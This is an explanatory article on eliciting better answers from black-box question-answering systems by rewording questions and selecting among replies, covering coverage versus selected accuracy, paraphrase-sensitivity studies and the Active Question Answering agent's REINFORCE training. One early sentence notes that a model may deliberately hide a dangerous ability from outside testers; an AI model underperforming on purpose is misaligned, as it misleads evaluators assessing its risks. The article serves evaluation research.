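# Eliciting better answers from a black-box question-answering system by rewording the question and selecting among the answers

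## How an outside agent questions a system it cannot look inside

A question-answering system is a computer program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. The kind most people encounter today is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Older kinds searched a collection of documents for a passage that fitted the question. With either kind, rewording a question without changing its meaning can change the answer. Duboue and Chu-Carroll (2006) gave an example from their system at IBM in *Answering the Question You Wish They Had Asked*. The system answered "Who invented the telephone?" with Alexander Graham Bell, but when asked "Who is credited with the invention of the telephone?" it returned Gutenberg and ranked Bell fourth.

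The system could produce Bell's name, but whether it did depended on how the question was worded. A person who got Gutenberg could have tried a second wording and found Bell, provided they had some way of telling that Bell was the better answer. A program can do the same by sending many versions of a question and keeping the reply that looks best. It can do this even when the system is a black box, meaning that its user can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the parameters (the numbers set by training), the activations (the intermediate values computed on the way to an answer) or the gradients (which show how a small change in those numbers would change the output).

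Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders who test new AI models for dangerous abilities often cannot look inside them. If an ability shows up only under some wordings, or if the model hides it on purpose, a tester who asks once may wrongly conclude that the model lacks it.

### The loop

A component called the reformulator turns the original question, q₀, into n rewordings, q₁ to qₙ. The agent sends each one to the system and gets back an answer, aᵢ = f(qᵢ), where f is whatever the system does to a question. The agent does not know f and can only try it on one question at a time. A second component, the selector, then picks one answer from a₁ to aₙ and returns it to the user.

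This notation follows *Ask the Right Questions* (2017), by Buck, Bulian and colleagues, who built such an agent at Google. They graded every answer against q₀, whichever rewording had produced it, so a rewording got no credit for a perfect answer to a different question.

*Open Sourcing Active Question Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Huebscher and Nogueira, 2018) illustrates the loop with "When was Tesla born?". The agent sends "When is Tesla's birthday" and "Which year was Tesla born", compares the replies and returns "July 10 1856". The invented example below goes less smoothly and is more instructive. It uses a quiz clue whose correct answer is "watt".

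| | Wording sent | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | This unit of power bears the name of a Scottish engineer | James Watt |
| q₁ | Which unit of power bears the name of a Scottish engineer? | watt |
| q₂ | Which Scottish engineer gave his name to a unit of power? | James Watt |
| q₃ | unit power Scottish engineer | horsepower |

The first rewording, q₁, is a paraphrase because it keeps the meaning of the clue. The second is not, because it asks for a person, so "James Watt" is a good answer to it but a wrong answer to q₀. The third is a string of keywords like those people type into search engines. All of them count as rewordings because the agent may send anything that might bring back the right answer.

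The table includes the reply to the original question. Keeping that reply in the pool is optional, but it takes one query and ensures that the best answer in the pool is at least as good as the one the user would have had anyway.

### Coverage and selected accuracy

In the invented example, the system returned the correct answer, but a selector that picks the most frequent answer would still choose "James Watt" and get the question wrong. Evaluating such an agent therefore requires measuring both coverage, the share of questions for which at least one returned answer is correct, and selected accuracy, the share for which the selector's choice is correct.

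Selected accuracy can never exceed coverage, and the proof is short. For each question, let c be 1 if the pool contains a correct answer and 0 if it does not, and let s be 1 if the selector's choice is correct and 0 otherwise. The selector can only return something from the pool, so s can be 1 only where c is 1. Average s and c over all the questions and the first average cannot be larger than the second. A perfect selector makes them equal, which is why coverage doubles as the score of a perfect selector. (A component that reads the replies and then writes an answer of its own escapes the bound. But it has become a second question-answering system, and its successes say little about the first.)

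The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it can be large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) put 128 mathematics problems to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old language model, up to 10,000 times each. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the attempts, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best result from the usual selection methods rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Even with a correct answer available for nearly every problem, these methods picked a wrong one more than half the time.

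Brown and colleagues estimate coverage for k attempts without running a separate experiment for every k. Suppose the system has answered a question n times and c of the answers (here a count, no longer a 0 or 1) are correct. The chance that k answers drawn at random from the n include a correct one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. With ten answers, two of them correct, and k = 3, this gives 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Averaging over the questions gives the coverage.

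A high coverage figure can be misleading on its own. Coverage never falls with more attempts, and a system that gives every possible answer some probability will reach 100% given enough of them. Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Pythia-160M, a very weak model, from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems by making 10,000 attempts at each. They graded only the final answer, so part of that gain may well be luck. The right comparison is the chance baseline, the coverage that guessing alone would reach with the same number of attempts.

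### When an answer counts as correct

All of this assumes that someone can tell whether an answer is correct, which is harder than it sounds. Two automatic measures have dominated the field, and *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a large reading-comprehension test, gives the usual definitions. Exact match gives 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Token-level F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and if a question has several reference answers, the best match counts.

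F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case in which one person wrote "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". With the shorter version as the reference and "the" ignored, two of the longer version's four words match, so precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/2. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, and exact match is 0. When Rajpurkar and colleagues graded human answers against other human answers, people scored only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, mostly because of mismatches like this one.

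Partial credit can also reward wrong answers. In the invented quiz, the wrong answer "James Watt" scores 0.67 against "watt", the same as the right answer with extra words. Ignoring capitals, its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1/1.

The padding has become a bigger problem now that language models reply in whole sentences. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "Sweden". The reply "Sweden" scores 1.00, and "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40 if the article counts as a word. In the same paper, changing only the instructions on how to answer raised one model's average F1 from 18.7% to 52.9%. An agent that rewords questions could achieve a similar gain just by prompting shorter replies. For this reason the paper uses another language model as its grader.

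The bound from the previous section also holds for F1, by the same argument, when c is the best F1 in the pool and s is the F1 of the selected answer.

### Wording, chance and added help

An agent that wants a different answer can change more than the question's wording, and studies in this area differ in what they change.

Many language models choose each next token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same question can therefore get different answers. Brown and colleagues used repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times, without a reformulator.

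When a system samples its answers at random, sending it twenty rewordings of a question varies both the wording and the random sampling, and asking the original question twenty times might have raised coverage just as much. One solution is to switch the randomness off. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 models in *Same Question, Different Answers*, so the differences they saw between paraphrases came from the wording. They also report coverage, which they call "maximum capability", across the original question and its paraphrases. Testers who cannot switch the randomness off need to compare the rewordings with an equal number of identical askings.

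An agent can also add material to the question. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained a small model to write advice for each question, which a larger black-box model then read along with the question. On a test of tax calculations, GPT-5.2 improved from 67.2% correct to 85.6%. Before the advisor was trained, its advice lowered the score of another model, GPT-4.1 mini, from 64.8% to 52.0%. The test had only 25 questions, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain, but the drop suggests that added text can hurt.

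The same advice can be used for many questions. In *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026), a trained model is given ten of another model's attempts at a task and writes one set of instructions for every question of that kind. This raised accuracy on a collection of puzzles by 16.8 percentage points, to 51.6%. The trained model was also given information about which of the ten attempts were correct, which an agent facing a new question without an answer key does not have.

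A hint goes further than advice because it gives away part of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. Random first tokens lowered accuracy, so the benefit came from having the right one. But only someone who already knows the answer can supply the right token, and Sok and colleagues note that the cue carries information about the answer.

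Rewordings can leak the answer in the same way. "Which unit of power bears the name of James Watt?" would probably get "watt" from almost any system, and the credit would belong mostly to whoever wrote the question. Elicitation aims to get a system to show the best performance it is capable of, so it matters a good deal whether a rewording only paraphrases the question, leaving the system to produce the answer, or gives a hint that supplies part of it.

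### From search engines to question answering

Rewording queries is a much older idea than language models. Librarians and search engineers faced what they called the vocabulary problem. If a person searches for "buy" and a document uses "purchase", a system that matches words won't find it. The standard remedy is to add related terms to the query, which Azad and Deepak (2017), in *Query Expansion Techniques for Information Retrieval*, trace to Maron and Kuhns's 1960 work on a mechanised library. Rocchio made it well known in 1971 with relevance feedback, in which the user marks the useful results and the system adjusts the query to match. Web search made the vocabulary problem worse in the 1990s, because the number of pages grew rapidly while queries were still only two or three words long.

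*Learning Search Engine Specific Query Transformations for Question Answering* (Agichtein, Lawrence and Gravano, 2001) came close to the modern loop of rewording a question and selecting among the answers. Its program, Tritus, queried two commercial search engines, AltaVista and Google, without access to their internals. It collected phrases that tend to occur in answers from about 30,000 question-and-answer pairs, tested them on the engines and kept those that brought back good pages. For example, "What is a hard disk?" might become a search for "hard disk" near the words "used to", because a definition is likely to contain them. Tritus sent up to 15 such versions of each question and re-ranked the combined results. The best phrases differed between the two engines.

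Volunteers judged the results for 89 questions without knowing which program had found each page. On average, Tritus did better than the search engine it ran on. For "who was" questions, the share of top-ranked pages containing an answer rose from 27% with plain Google to 57% with Tritus, but for "how do I" questions it fell from 69% to 50%, with 15 questions of each type. Agichtein and colleagues also checked whether users could have found the same pages by scrolling further through Google's results for the original question. The first 150 results contained only about 45% of the relevant pages that Tritus had found, even though Google had indexed all of them.

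Duboue and Chu-Carroll applied the idea to a system that returns answers and measured how much it could gain from always using the best wording of each question. They machine-translated each question into another language and back, using up to 11 languages, which turned 712 test questions into 15,802 paraphrases. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, in which a question scores 1 if the correct answer is first in the system's list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to fifth place, and 0 otherwise. The original questions scored 0.345. Using the answer key to pick the best version of every question would have raised the score to 0.48.

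Almost none of that gain could be achieved without the answer key. About 5% of the paraphrases did better than the original question, 65% did the same and 30% did worse. The better ones raised a question's score by 0.5 on average, and the worse ones lowered it by 0.75. Picking a paraphrase at random should therefore lower the score by about 0.2 (0.05 × 0.5 minus 0.30 × 0.75), and random picking did drop it to 0.156. Duboue and Chu-Carroll trained a selector that replaced the original question only when it was certain. It replaced 14 of the 712 questions, improved the results for two of them and reached a score of 0.347.

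Their chooser had to pick one paraphrase before the system had answered anything, whereas Google's 2017 agent sent all its paraphrases and then chose among the answers.

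## How much an answer depends on the wording of the question

Rewording a question is useful only if it can change the answer. About a third of Duboue and Chu-Carroll's paraphrases changed a question's score, but their system dates from 2006, and a modern language model's answers might vary much less with the wording. Faghih and colleagues tested this on 13 models with the randomness switched off.

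### The experiment

Faghih and colleagues took their questions from four public tests. SimpleQA supplied 1,129 questions about short, often obscure facts, and TruthfulQA supplied 511 about things that many people get wrong. The other questions were 989 school arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and 152 harder competition problems from MATH-500. Four of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1), two from Meta's Llama family and seven from Alibaba's Qwen family. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

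GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each request included one hint, which asked either for a neutral change (reorder the clauses, use safe synonyms, turn the question into a statement) or for a tone such as formal, casual or polite. A paraphrase then had to pass three checks:

- It had to share less than 80% of its words with the original, counted against the shorter of the two texts. This removed near-copies.
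- GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as a judge, had to accept that both versions asked for the same thing.
- A separate program, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, had to find that each version followed from the other.

On GSM8K this left an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question.

For the mathematics problems, numerically equal answers counted as the same, such as 0.25 and 1/4. For the factual questions, four language models acted as judges, and each labelled a reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A label counted only if at least three judges agreed on it, including both OpenAI judges.

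The table below defines the measures and gives two examples. Qwen-3 4B is a small model with 4 billion parameters.

| Measure | What it counts | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Qwen-3 4B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Questions answered correctly in the original wording | 38.3% | 35.7% |
| Average accuracy | Share of a question's wordings answered correctly, averaged over all questions | 37.4% | 38.6% |
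| Majority-vote accuracy | Questions for which "correct" is the most common label | 38.4% | 37.8% |
| Any-correct accuracy | Questions answered correctly in at least one wording | 49.2% | 63.0% |
| All-correct accuracy | Questions answered correctly in every wording | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Mismatch rate | Questions for which the original wording's label differs from the most common label | 13.9% | 19.0% |
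| Conflict rate | Sets of paraphrases that received at least two different labels | 29.7% | 47.4% |

Any-correct accuracy is the same measure as coverage. Its definition includes the original wording, but the published figures seem to leave it out. GPT-4.1 missed 61.7% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording and answered 20.4% of those correctly on at least one paraphrase. Adding those 12.6 points to the original 38.3% gives 50.9%, slightly more than the 49.2% in the table. The majority vote here counts labels that only someone with the answer key can assign.

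### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Judged by average accuracy, wording hardly matters. Across all 13 models and four tests, average accuracy differed from original accuracy by at most 7.3 points, and by less than 4 points on the two factual tests.

Answers to individual questions were much less steady. The mismatch rate reached 23% and the conflict rate almost 48%. Qwen-3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23.1% on TruthfulQA even though its majority-vote accuracy was the same as its original accuracy.

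This can happen because gains and losses cancel out. On SimpleQA, the majority of paraphrases overturned 11.3% of GPT-4.1's correct answers and corrected 7.2% of its other answers. Because GPT-4.1 had fewer correct answers than other answers, the losses came to 4.3% of all questions and the gains to 4.4%, so the score changed by 0.1 points.

The conflict rate overstates what an agent could gain from rewording. On the factual tests, a set of paraphrases counts as conflicting if one of them gets a wrong answer and another gets "I don't know". Qwen-3 1.7B had conflicting labels in 47.2% of its SimpleQA sets, but it answered only 2.4% of the questions correctly on at least one paraphrase. In nearly all of the conflicting sets, the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer, so a selector had no correct answer to choose.

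The gap between original and any-correct accuracy is a better guide. Faghih and colleagues found that it tends to be widest for models of middling strength. It was 27 points for Qwen-3 4B on TruthfulQA, compared with 9 for GPT-4.1 on the same test. (Whether a correct answer to one paraphrase out of eight means that the model knew the answer is a separate question.)

The gap also depends on the number of paraphrases. With fifty per question, the same model would probably show a wider gap and a lower all-correct accuracy. The all-correct figures for the two mathematics tests need extra caution because Faghih and colleagues report two different sets. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, one table lists 70.0% and another lists 87.2%.

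### Larger models and longer reasoning

Six of the models belong to one family, Qwen-3, and differ mainly in size. Each can also run in a reasoning mode, in which it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. These are their mismatch rates on two of the tests:

| Parameters | GSM8K | GSM8K with reasoning | SimpleQA | SimpleQA with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 17.7% | 12.5% | 9.1% | 28.4% |
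| 1.7 billion | 11.4% | 7.2% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 4 billion | 5.7% | 3.8% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| 8 billion | 4.8% | 2.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% |
| 14 billion | 3.3% | 3.1% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| 32 billion | 4.1% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

On arithmetic, both size and reasoning make the answers steadier. Reasoning also lowered the mismatch rate at every size on TruthfulQA and MATH-500.

On SimpleQA, by contrast, a larger model helps only a little, and reasoning raised the mismatch rate for four of the six models. The smallest model looks consistent without reasoning only because it declined to answer 90% of the questions. With reasoning, it declined 38% and guessed at the rest. Writing out the steps of a calculation can catch a misreading, but reasoning probably does little for a model that doesn't have the fact.

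The comparison is also less precise than the reported decimal places make it look, because the scored questions differ between the two modes. For the 8-billion-parameter model on SimpleQA, 1,042 questions were scored without reasoning and 813 with it.

### Did the paraphrases change the question?

All of this assumes that the paraphrases kept the meaning of the question, and small changes can alter it. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which match only if the speaker meant that kind of club. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" mean nearly the same thing, but the same substitution fails in "I dislike chihuahuas", because the speaker may still love dogs. Arithmetic problems are more sensitive to rewording, because losing one condition can change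 the answer.

Faghih and colleagues had five people judge about 1,250 pairs of questions. The judges agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of the pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K.

GSM8K had the lowest agreement and the oddest results. Twelve of the 13 models lost between 4.3 and 6.4 points of average accuracy there, however strong they were. Qwen-3 0.6B solved 62.7% of the original problems and lost 4.4 points, while GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% and lost 4.3. If unfamiliar phrasing were confusing the models, the weak ones should have lost more.

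A fixed share of faulty paraphrases would produce roughly this pattern. People and the automatic checks disagreed on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs. If the paraphrase had changed the problem in most of those cases, that would explain most or all of the loss. The majority-vote results also support this explanation. GPT-4.1's majority-vote accuracy was only 0.4 points below its original accuracy, so most of its new errors were on isolated paraphrases of problems that it otherwise solved.

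Faghih and colleagues also tried a stricter rule on GSM8K, under which a second, newer model had to accept each paraphrase as well. This raised agreement with the human judges to about 97.7%. With GPT-5 as the second judge, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%, so faulty paraphrases seem to have caused a third to a half of an already small effect. The weak models' rates hardly changed. Llama-3 8B's went from 13.7% to 13.1% and Qwen-3 0.6B's rose from 17.7% to 18.8%, so faulty paraphrases do not explain these models' sensitivity to wording. Faghih and colleagues do not report average accuracy under the stricter rule, so it is unclear how much of the 4-to-6-point loss would disappear.

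Faulty paraphrases affect all-correct accuracy the most. If 7.6% of paraphrases were faulty and fell at random into sets of eight, 47% of the sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.924⁸), and even a perfect model could fail on all of those sets. Any-correct accuracy is much less affected, because the model needs to answer only one paraphrase in each set correctly.

### Did the grading cause it?

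A model can give the same answer in a different form, and a rigid grader may then mark it wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from such grading errors. They kept the questions the same and varied the template (the instructions and formatting around a question) in 12 ways.

Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, was tested on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Its score ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when the scoring method compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. When another language model judged Gemma-2's replies instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Using a judge made little difference on competition mathematics, where the automatic grader already recognised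 equivalent expressions.

This is strong evidence that rigid grading can produce very large swings in a model's average score. The evidence is weaker for individual questions. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answer was right under every template or wrong under every template. They take this as a sign of stability, but the other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, even with people doing the grading and no randomness in the model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%.

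Both studies tested GPT-4.1-mini. On SimpleQA, human graders found that for 12% of questions, the model answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. In Faghih and colleagues' experiment, its any-correct accuracy is 14 points higher than its all-correct accuracy, so paraphrasing changed whether it was right on a similar share of questions. The similarity may be partly luck, given samples of 50 questions. On competition mathematics, the two studies' figures differ more, at 32% and at most 12%.

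Faghih and colleagues used judges to grade the factual answers and matched equivalent numbers, which avoids the main problem that Hua and colleagues identified. The judges can still make mistakes, and a mistake on one paraphrase looks like a change in the model's answer.

### Multiple-choice tests

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, ran a much larger but looser experiment, giving 34 models about 53,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases by GPT-4o mini. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the test. On MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

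The grading objection applies here to some extent, because Lunardi and colleagues took the model's most probable next token as its answer. But they used the same template throughout, so a formatting problem should have affected originals and paraphrases alike.

Their check that the paraphrases kept the question's meaning is a bigger weakness. The number of different answers rose steadily as they added paraphrases, and they treat this as a sign that the meaning was preserved. But adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of different answers, and paraphrases that changed the question's meaning would have increased it too.

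Their results also show why consistency alone is a poor goal. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones were more accurate (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models the relationship was reversed (−0.51). Four of the weakest models had identical scores on all six tests, at about the level of guessing, as they would if they always picked the same option.

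*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) is a test made up entirely of questions on which one model's accuracy depended on the wording. Llama-3.1-8B answered each candidate question in three wordings, each with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question if the model got all eight orders right for one or two of the wordings but not for all three. About a third of the candidates qualified (10,274 of 31,610). This share shouldn't be read as a general rate of sensitivity to wording, because one wrong answer in eight was enough to make a wording fail.

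Choi then took the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question and averaged it over the questions. The published score is the negative base-2 logarithm of this average, so a higher score means steadier accuracy. On general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.19, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 3.22, or 11 points. Some of that difference arises because Choi chose questions on which the smaller model had already proved inconsistent.

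### Recent models on easy questions

The models in these experiments are well behind the best ones available in late 2026. The closest thing to a test of current models is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 text and image prompts that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer correctly all four times, across repeated runs and variants of a prompt, these five averaged 85.8% and the best of them reached 92.4%.

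Rare, random errors would produce much of that drop even if the models had no particular trouble with certain versions of a prompt. If four independent tries each succeed 97% of the time, all four will succeed 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴), which is nearly the same result.

The test doesn't isolate wording either, because its variants change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues chose their starting prompts because at least one of five recent models had failed on them, so errors are more common than they would be on ordinary easy questions. 73% of the wrong answers involved reading an image, where rewording the text may not help much.

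The five best models each gave at least one correct answer out of four in every group of related prompts, so their coverage was 100%.

### Why wording might matter

Memorisation could explain some of the answers lost to rewording, since a model that saw the test questions during training should do better on the original wording than on a paraphrase. Lunardi and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing older tests, which are more likely to have ended up in training data, with newer ones. More models did better on the original wording in the older tests, but with only six tests the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant. Faghih and colleagues add that paraphrases often succeed where the original failed, which memorising the original can't explain.

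Faghih and colleagues suggest two other causes. Two wordings of a question may produce different internal representations, which lead the model to different stored information. A model may also have learned to react to superficial features of a question, such as particular phrases. Both are plausible, but the researchers examined only the models' outputs, so their experiment can't test either. Nine of their 13 models have public parameters, so other researchers could check both explanations by examining the internals of those models.

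Choi provides some indirect evidence for the second idea, having trained three small models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that their answer stayed the same. On general knowledge, all three became more consistent and more accurate. On mathematics, the results were mixed. Llama-3.1-8B became more consistent, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Training can evidently reduce sensitivity to wording, though practice on questions from the same sources may also have helped.

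A simpler possible explanation, which none of these experiments tested, is that when a model's two best candidate answers are nearly tied, any small change to the input, including a new wording, could change which one it gives. This would fit the finding that the gap between original and any-correct accuracy is widest for models of middling strength, since they probably have the most questions with nearly tied answers. If this explanation is right, repeated sampling might produce many of the same correct answers, but Faghih and colleagues did not make that comparison.

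## The Active Question Answering agent and what its parts contributed

The wording of a question can determine whether a system answers it correctly, but an agent benefits from this only if it can write helpful rewordings and recognise the right answer. Buck and colleagues trained a separate neural network for each task and called the agent Active Question Answering, or AQA. The paper first appeared in 2017, and the final version appeared in 2018 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

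AQA is the founding work on agents that learn to question a black-box system. Its networks are tiny by today's standards, and other systems soon overtook its scores. It is still worth studying because the published results include scores for partial versions of the agent. Readers can use these to estimate how much of the improvement came from better questions and how much from choosing among many answers.

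### Quiz clues and search snippets

The questions are clues from *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. One clue is "This 'Father of Our Country' didn't really chop down a cherry tree", and the answer is George Washington. For *SearchQA*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) took clues and answers from an online archive of the show, sent each clue to Google and saved the text snippets it returned. A system tested on SearchQA has to find the answer in those snippets.

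Some web pages print old *Jeopardy!* clues with their answers. To exclude these, Dunn and colleagues removed every snippet that contained an exact copy of the clue, the episode's air date, or the words "Jeopardy!", "quiz" or "trivia". They also dropped clues whose answers were longer than three words or appeared in none of the snippets. That left 140,461 clues with about 50 snippets each. They used 99,820 for training, 13,393 for validation (checking a system during development) and 27,248 for the final test. The validation and test clues come from later years of the show than the training clues.

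The answering system read the same Google search snippets however a clue was reworded, so a new wording could only change which words it picked out of them. To save time, Buck and colleagues gave it only the first ten snippets. For about 10% of the clues, these did not contain the answer, so even a perfect agent would have failed.

The answering system also received the "original question" in lower case and without most of the short common words, which made it less natural than the clue on television. For example, "The Cleveland Peninsula is about 40 miles northwest of Ketchikan in this state" became "cleveland peninsula 40 miles northwest ketchikan state". AQA's gains are therefore relative to a stripped-down clue, and Buck and colleagues' results don't show how the answering system would have done with the full sentence.

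### The answering system

The black box was BiDAF, a reading-comprehension program that Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues introduced in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016). It has about 2.6 million parameters, roughly 1/3,000 as many as Llama-3-8B. It answers questions by copying a stretch of words from the text it is given.

It begins by turning every word of the clue and the snippets into a list of numbers, based on the word's spelling and on how people use it in other texts, and adjusts these numbers to take account of the neighbouring words. Then it compares every word in the snippets with every word in the clue. The comparison runs in both directions (hence "bi-directional"): for each snippet word, BiDAF works out which clue words matter most, and it also looks for the snippet words that most resemble some word in the clue. Another part of the network reads through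 the snippets with this information attached. Finally, each snippet word gets one probability of being the first word of the answer and another of being the last. BiDAF returns the stretch from word k to word l, with k no later than l, for which

P(answer starts at k) × P(answer ends at l)

is largest.

Rewording a clue can change the answer, probably because changing one word also changes its comparison with every word in the snippets, which shifts the start and end probabilities. When Seo and colleagues removed the step that links each word of the text to the relevant words of the question, F1 on SQuAD fell from 77.3 to 67.7.

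The procedure is deterministic, so sending BiDAF the same clue twenty times would return the same answer each time. Repeated sampling therefore could not have helped, and every difference among the answers comes from the wording. Most later experiments with language models do not isolate the effect of wording as cleanly.

Buck and colleagues trained BiDAF on the SearchQA training clues and then froze its parameters. On the test clues it scored 34.6 F1, compared with 22.8 for the neural network that Dunn and colleagues had tried. Huebscher and Nogueira point out that BiDAF had already been trained on this task with correct answers. One might have expected it to do best on clues worded like those in its training data.

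### Learning to paraphrase

The reformulator is the kind of model that then dominated machine translation. It takes one sequence of tokens and generates another, one token at a time, from a vocabulary of about 16,000. Translation models can learn from huge collections of sentence pairs in two languages, but good collections of paired English sentences were scarce, so Buck and colleagues started with translation.

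The model learned to translate mainly from United Nations documents with 11.4 million sentences, each in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Six languages make 30 ordered pairs, such as French to Russian, which gave about 340 million training examples. A marker at the start of each example identified the source and target languages. After training, the researchers had the model translate from English into English, a pair that was not in its training data.

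The results were poor. The model's top-ranked rewording of "What month, day and year did Super Bowl 50 take place?" was "What month and year goes back to the morning and year?"

Buck and colleagues then continued training the model on question paraphrases from the Paralex database, which holds about 35 million pairs, many of them bad. They kept a pair only if its Jaccard coefficient was above 0.5. This coefficient is the number of words the two questions share, divided by the number of different words in both together. They also kept at most four paraphrases of any question, which left 1.5 million pairs. The model now turned the Super Bowl question into "What year did superbowl take place?"

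That reads much better, but it leaves out the request for the month and day. So the reformulator was already producing rewordings that were not strict paraphrases before it was rewarded for getting answers from BiDAF.

Paraphrasing was meant to be only a starting point for the agent. Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2018) explain in a companion paper why it needed one. With 16,000 tokens to choose from at each step, there are about 10⁴² possible ten-token questions, nearly all of them gibberish. A reformulator that began by choosing tokens at random would almost never produce a question that brought back a right answer, so it would have almost nothing to learn from.

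### Learning from the answers

In the last stage of its training, the reformulator learned from BiDAF's answers. Nobody had a list of the best rewordings for each clue, so Buck and colleagues could not train it on examples of them. They used reinforcement learning instead, in which a program tries something, receives a score for the outcome and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

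Write π(q | q₀) for the probability that the reformulator turns the original question q₀ into the rewording q. Since it writes one token at a time, this is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in q, each given q₀ and the tokens before it. The reward R(f(q)) is the F1 of BiDAF's answer to q, measured against the correct answer to q₀. Training tries to make the average reward as large as possible:

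J = Σ π(q | q₀) × R(f(q)),

where the sum runs over every possible rewording q.

The usual way to train a neural network is to compute how the score would change if each parameter changed slightly, and then to move the parameters in the direction that improves it. At first sight the black box makes this impossible, because the agent cannot compute how f reacts to a small change. But the reformulator's parameters affect only π. They change how often the agent asks a given question and have no effect on what BiDAF replies. The gradient of J is therefore Σ ∇π(q | q₀) × R(f(q)), and because ∇π equals π × ∇log π, it can be written as an average over the reformulator's own rewordings:

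∇J = average of R(f(q)) × ∇log π(q | q₀).

The agent can estimate this by sampling N rewordings, sending them to BiDAF and averaging the results:

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σ R(f(qᵢ)) × ∇log π(qᵢ | q₀).

This is REINFORCE, a standard method from the early 1990s. It needs nothing from the black box except answers that someone can score.

In this simple form the estimate is noisy. Because F1 is never negative, the method raises the probability of almost any rewording it samples, good or mediocre, and the direction of each step depends heavily on which rewordings are sampled. This often makes training unstable. Buck and colleagues reduced the noise by subtracting a baseline, B(q₀), the average reward for rewordings of the same question, which they also estimated by sampling. The factor R(f(qᵢ)) then becomes R(f(qᵢ)) − B(q₀).

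The three rewordings of the "watt" clue from the invented quiz led to the answers "watt", "James Watt" and "horsepower", with F1 scores of 1, 0.67 and 0. Without a baseline, training would make the first two rewordings more likely and would not directly change the probability of the third. Subtracting the average score of 0.56 as a baseline gives factors of +0.44, +0.11 and −0.56, so training also makes the rewording that led to "horsepower" less likely.

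Subtracting the baseline doesn't bias the estimate. The probabilities of all the rewordings always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π is zero, and so is the average of B(q₀) × ∇log π. (The example also shows a weakness of the reward itself. "James Watt" is wrong, but its partial credit puts it above the baseline, so training would encourage the rewording that produced it.)

Buck and colleagues ran into another problem in their own experiments. The reformulator often settled on a single way of rewording each question, which was not the best one, and stopped trying others. Once that happens there is no way back, since the method can learn only from rewordings that it samples. To prevent this, they added a reward for staying undecided. It uses entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token gets nearly all of it:

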